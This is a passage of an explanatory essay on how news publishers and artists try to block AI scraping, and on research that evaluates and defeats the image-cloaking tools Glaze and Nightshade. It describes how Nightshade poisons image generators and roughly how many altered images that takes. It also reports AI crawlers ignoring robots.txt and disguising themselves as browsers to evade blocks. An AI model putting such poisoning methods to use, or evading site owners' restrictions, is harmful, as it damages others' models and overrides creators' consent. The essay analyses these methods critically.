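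| Crawler blocking | Refuses visitors that the server identifies as crawlers | A heuristic technical barrier |
| Payment gates | Refuse identified crawlers that don't pay | A technical barrier, plus consent to be identified and to pay |
| Licenses and website terms | Set out what an AI company may do with the text | Consent and contract law |
| Lawsuits | Ask a court for damages or a ban | Law |

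Many publishers started with robots.txt, a public file of instructions for crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75 percent of top publishers had used it to tell AI crawlers to stay away, mostly from mid-2023. In the six weeks after a publisher did so, its weekly visits fell by about 7 percent compared with publishers that had not. Bots alone do not seem to explain the fall, because a panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain drop. Publishers may have lost readers who would have noticed their names in chatbots' answers. The analysis covers only the period before May 2024, when Google began adding AI summaries to its search results.

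A crawler can ignore robots.txt. TollBit, which sells payment systems for AI crawlers, reported that 30 percent of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 went against the file, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The rate was 42 percent for the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor the file, because they saw neither request it. Anthropic's program did request it, but the test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment could not show whether the program obeys a ban.

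A server can enforce its rules by refusing to answer. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 18 percent of reputable news sites appeared to turn away visitors that identified themselves as one of Anthropic's crawlers. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time go further and now block any AI bot that isn't on an approved list. Their main complaint, which much of the industry shares, is that AI companies take many pages and send back few readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for about a fifth of the web. Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

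Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. A year later it announced stricter settings, to start on 15 September 2026, that would allow crawling for search but block AI training and agents on pages with ads. Such blocks work only on crawlers that the server can identify. Chen and colleagues found, for instance, that xAI's program identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks. Frederick Jahn, whose company sells protection against hidden crawlers, estimates in Digiday's *Media Briefing* that they account for a quarter of the traffic on major news sites. That figure is hard to check because most publishers fail to notice these crawlers.

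A crawler can digitally sign its requests to prove which company runs it, so an impostor cannot use that company's name to get in. But signatures don't help a site detect a crawler that leaves its requests unsigned and poses as a human reader.

Payment gates have the same limitation. Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business sell them, according to *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026). TollBit's software is on more than 7,000 publishers' sites. Its co-founder, whose company profits if publishers agree with him, argues in *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (Tobitt, 2026) that blocking alone is "a losing game" because it encourages bots to get better at evasion.

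Publishers may earn very little even from crawlers that pay. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of pages and reuse them for other customers, for about half an hour at OpenAI and a day or more at the other two. If a publisher charges one cent per fetch and a stored copy helps answer 500 questions, the publisher earns one cent instead of the $5 it would earn from 500 separate fetches. Ceramic, an AI search company working with Cloudflare, is testing a system that pays publishers each time Ceramic sends an extract from one of their pages to an AI model, though publishers have to trust Ceramic's count.

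Le Monde blocks almost all automated visitors unless their owners have signed a license, as OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity have. It now hopes to recognize agents that work for its subscribers. An agent could prove through a login system that its user has paid, and Le Monde could then decide what to send. Checking the account would replace guessing whether a visitor is human, but Le Monde would still depend on its license or the law to control what the AI company does with the text.

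Smaller publishers have less bargaining power. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Publishers versus bots* that Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews, has put "search-only" conditions in its website terms. The terms do not stop a crawler from taking a page, but they may give the company grounds for a legal claim. Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, has written to Common Crawl demanding that it stop using members' articles. The New York Times and Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag, have sued OpenAI.

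Lawsuits may already influence which articles AI browsers read. In the Columbia Journalism Review's test, Atlas seemed to avoid reading articles from companies that were suing OpenAI, while Comet did not. When the reporters asked Atlas for a PCMag article, it compiled a summary from tweets, syndicated copies and other coverage. For a New York Times article, it summarized reports on the same subject from four other news organizations, three of which had licensing deals with OpenAI. Even if a login keeps an article's text from people who haven't paid, an agent can still find the same news elsewhere.

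## Glaze and Nightshade, which cannot be repaired after publication

Most independent artists need strangers to see their work in order to find clients, so they can't keep it behind a login. Anyone who can see a picture can also save it and use it to train an image generator. Researchers at the University of Chicago offer two free programs that alter a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze is meant to stop a model trained on the picture from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to damage the model. Both use the same kind of small, carefully chosen changes that fool image classifiers.

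### How Glaze disguises a style

To copy an artist's style, a forger can take a public text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the artist's work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this may take only 20 works and less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

Such models convert each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describes its content and style. Glaze tries to change the features that represent style. It first uses an existing model to repaint the artist's picture x in a different style T. A charcoal portrait might become an oil painting in the manner of Van Gogh, with the same sitter in the same pose. Glaze then looks for a small change δ to the original that solves

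minimize Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ) subject to |δ| < p

Here Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture, Φ converts a picture into features, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. The parameter p limits a measure of how different the altered picture looks from the original to people. Because the repainted picture shows the same subject as the original, the search concentrates on style. The altered portrait still looks like charcoal to a person, but a model that trains on many such portraits associates the artist with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

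Shan and colleagues asked more than 1,100 artists and other members of the art community to judge the results. When the forger trained on unaltered pictures, participants judged the artist's style successfully protected in only 4.6 percent of ratings. With Glaze at p = 0.05, the figure was 93.3 percent. More than 92 percent of participants were willing to post pictures altered this much, and nearly a third would have accepted the plainly visible changes at p = 0.2.

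Ratings stayed above 85 percent when the researchers tried to remove the alterations. However, the raters counted a forgery as a failure if it was ugly, and the removal methods tested often damaged the pictures. A forger with a less damaging method might therefore do much better.

### How Nightshade damages a concept

Glaze protects one artist against a forger who trains mainly on her pictures, while Nightshade is aimed at companies that train general models on hundreds of millions of images from the web. Even in such a large collection, few of the images concern any one subject, as *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out. In a popular collection of 600 million, more than 92 percent of the concepts examined each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images. To change what a model learns about dogs, an attacker therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs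 and closely related subjects.

Nightshade solves nearly the same minimization problem as Glaze, but the target picture shows a different subject. It might alter a photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, while the caption still says "dog". A model that trains on enough of these photographs draws cats when a user asks for dogs. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so the user can't avoid it by rewording the request.

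In the tests, about 100 altered images were usually enough to spoil a model's pictures of a concept, and 200 did so at least 84 percent of the time. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, with 100 images each, its pictures of other subjects got worse too.

The figure of 100 depends on how the company trains its model. Three of the four models tested had already finished their main training, and the researchers updated them with only 100,000 new images. In a separate experiment on a model trained from scratch, the attack required altered images equal to about 2 percent of the ordinary images related to the concept. The three existing models had seen an average of 986,000 such images per concept. At that proportion, spoiling one concept in a similar model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 altered images.

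### The 2024 user study

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had earlier broken many defenses for image classifiers. The researchers protected 18 images by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then tried four ways of removing the protection, using mostly standard tools. They fine-tuned a model on the resulting images and had it draw 10 subjects in each artist's style.

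For comparison, they also trained a model on the unprotected originals. Five paid online raters looked at each pair of forgeries and chose the one with better quality and, in a separate test, the one closer to the artist's style. If the removal worked perfectly, raters would choose the forgery made from protected art half the time. If the protection worked perfectly, they would almost never choose it. The table gives the average of the quality and style results:

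| Tool | No attempt at removal | Best single removal method | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 26.5% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 43.5% | 57.7% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 44.5% | 54.5% |

The last column exaggerates the forger's success, because the researchers used the raters' own votes to pick the best of four attempts and compared it with a single attempt from unprotected art. But a real forger can also make several versions and keep the one he likes best. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and it shows that one simple method removed most but not quite all of the protection.

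Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculate from the original evaluation that the figure should have been at most 10 percent, not 26.5. They attribute the difference mainly to the fine-tuning software. Glaze worked much better with its designers' program than with a common public one, and an artist can't control which program a forger uses.

The results varied widely between artists. With the best single method against Glaze, raters preferred the forgery 21 percent of the time for one contemporary artist and 56 percent for another. The first artist's style was hard to copy even from unprotected pictures, so Glaze may not be the reason for the lower figure. Artists cannot check how well Glaze protects their own work.

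The raters were not artists, unlike most raters in the original evaluation. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to help expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue, reasonably, that ordinary viewers matter because they are potential buyers. But the two studies also asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that small alterations of this kind cannot reliably protect artists. The most successful removal methods used techniques that existed before the tools came out, so forgers could have defeated the tools from the first day.

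### The reply and Glaze 2.1

The Chicago team confirmed on the Glaze website that the strongest removal method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, which came out after the user study. It objected that the method also destroys details of the original picture, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Smooth, flat styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable.

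Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 on only one artist, who works in a cartoon style, and still obtained almost perfect forgeries. They chose that style because it was one for which the developers claimed particular improvement in the release notes, but the result may not apply to a painter with heavy brushwork.

The team released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist the new method. It first tested them against its own imitation of the method. The critics then shared their code, which produced better pictures than the imitation, and the team added those results. It says version 2.1 is stronger than earlier versions but that the effect varies considerably between styles and artists. As evidence, its reply includes sample images but no success rates, so nobody can compare the improvement with the figures in the user study. The Glaze home page now offers version 2.2, and the only change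 it announces is support for newer graphics cards.

The team also rejects what it takes to be the critics' main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and says that artists will "re-glaze their images as needed". The critics' published claim is narrower, that a weak tool may lead artists to release work they would otherwise have kept back.

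### LightShed and general-purpose image models

Later attacks have weakened the case for both tools. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed*, which detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images without flagging any ordinary ones, and then effectively removed the alterations. The filters that Nightshade's designers originally tested caught fewer than half of the altered images. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze, although their main figures are for Nightshade.

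Anyone can download the protection tools and study how they alter a picture. The tools use no secret key that would make one artist's alterations unpredictable to others. More random alterations might be harder to remove, but they could ruin the picture. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that her team had considered stronger designs but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break them in another way. According to the LightShed project's website, the team gives its code only to researchers who request it and hopes to help develop better defenses.

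By 2026, removing such protection no longer required a special program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) showed that widely available image models could defeat six kinds of protection without being adapted to any of them. These models outperformed purpose-built removal tools in all four comparisons. The study's user ratings of copied styles cover Mist, not Glaze. The researchers also tried to design alterations that would survive their attack, but failed in both protection systems they tried.

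Larger and more advanced models were better at removing the alterations. A protected picture may therefore become easier to clean as image models improve, even if nobody is trying to defeat Glaze.

### Why a new version cannot protect old copies

A new filter rule restores an ad blocker's protection on the user's next visit. An artist can replace the picture on her own website with a newly glazed version, but not the copies that other people have already saved. In the earlier repair-time model, those copies have an infinite repair time.

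Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument before Glaze existed, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, which alter photographs of faces so that facial-recognition systems trained on them fail to identify the person later. The user alters each photograph once, and the alteration must fool every future system. A company that has collected the photographs can keep them until computer vision improves and then train a new system, without studying the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect no arms race, because the user cannot change photographs the company already has.

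A forger can save an artist's protected pictures and wait for the protection to be broken. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that someone finds a way to defeat a particular version of Glaze. The chance that the version still works is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, after five years and about 11 percent after ten. A new version protects only the pictures the artist posts from then on. If the forger needs 20 pictures and she posted 20 with the old version, he can use those once that version is defeated, even if her later pictures are still protected.

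Pictures posted before Glaze existed cause the same problem. Shan and colleagues found that raters still judged the protection successful 87.2 percent of the time when only a quarter of the artist's pictures in the forger's collection were glazed. But in that test, the forger trained on the whole collection. They acknowledge that a forger can copy an established artist's style from old pictures alone.

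This matters less if the artist's style has since changed. In their survey, more than 81 percent of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. For them, a few years of protection may be worth having.

Recorded ciphertexts face the same danger if their cipher later fails, but a sender who uses AES has more reason to expect the protection to last. AES has a long record of failed attacks and a safety margin measured in computing operations. Hönig and colleagues published their attack on Glaze about 15 months after the tool's release, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how long version 2.1 will last.

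A glazed picture also reveals more than a ciphertext does. An encrypted message looks random without the key, but Glaze limits visible changes, so the published picture looks almost the same as the original. A forger has to undo only a small alteration to a picture he can already see.

### Does Nightshade deter scraping?

Shan and colleagues, who designed Nightshade, hope it will discourage companies from scraping pictures without permission. Companies can ignore robots.txt, and artists often cannot tell whether they have. If scraped pictures might damage a model, a company has to spend money checking them, which makes buying a license more attractive. Shan and colleagues add that even a perfect detector could help artists, because a company that discarded every Nightshade image would not be training on the work those artists had protected.

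LightShed weakens this second argument, since a company that can remove the alterations has no need to discard the pictures. The argument about cost depends on how expensive the checking is. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time to train, at a cost of roughly $600,000. Assuming a detector needs a tenth of a second per picture, which has not been measured here, checking 600 million pictures would take about 16,700 hours and add 11 percent to the bill. That is probably not enough to change a large company's plans.

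There is little direct evidence about deterrence. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and the LightShed paper puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million. These numbers show that many people want protection, but not that any company has scraped less. Nightshade's designers had begun talks with companies that wanted to use it on their own pictures, but the Nightshade paper does not measure whether model developers changed their behavior.

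The evidence that Glaze hinders individual forgers is somewhat better. In the 2024 study, raters preferred the forgery only 26.5 percent of the time when the forger did not try to remove Glaze, well below the 50 percent that would indicate no protection. Glaze may therefore frustrate someone who downloads a few pictures and follows the usual instructions, but it is unlikely to stop a forger willing to spend a little more time on the pictures.

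### Does weak protection make artists less cautious?

The makers of Glaze never promised permanent protection. They warned in the original paper that a future method might expose pictures artists had already protected, and they say they have repeated this warning on their website, download page and Twitter, and in emails. They see Glaze as a way to help artists while lawsuits and regulation proceed slowly. In their reply to critics, they say most or all artists understand that the struggle is continuing.

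That last claim is hard to check because neither the Glaze survey nor the 2024 study reports asking artists how long they expected the protection to last. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge news release that artists need to hear that they are still at risk, which suggests she thinks some don't know. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) reports that some artists regard such tools as their only way to protect their work, though they may not expect the protection to be permanent.

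The critics' concern applies to a large group. More than 95 percent of the artists in the Glaze survey posted their work online, and 53 percent of those had reduced or removed it, or expected to, because of AI. If Glaze persuaded them to keep posting, its later failure would expose pictures they would otherwise have withheld. But 55 percent of the artists who planned to post less expected that doing so would significantly harm their careers.

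Nobody seems to have measured how many artists changed their minds because of Glaze. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* warns against linking artists' decisions to the release of particular tools without careful statistical analysis. More than 80 percent of the artists in the Glaze survey had already protected their work with watermarks or low-resolution copies, so many of them were used to posting pictures with imperfect protection.

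Whether Glaze helps an artist depends on whether she would post her picture without it. If she would, Glaze takes a few minutes of computing and slightly reduces the picture's quality, but it may stop a careless imitator. If she would post it only because she trusts Glaze, she should assume that someone will eventually be able to train on it as if it were unprotected.
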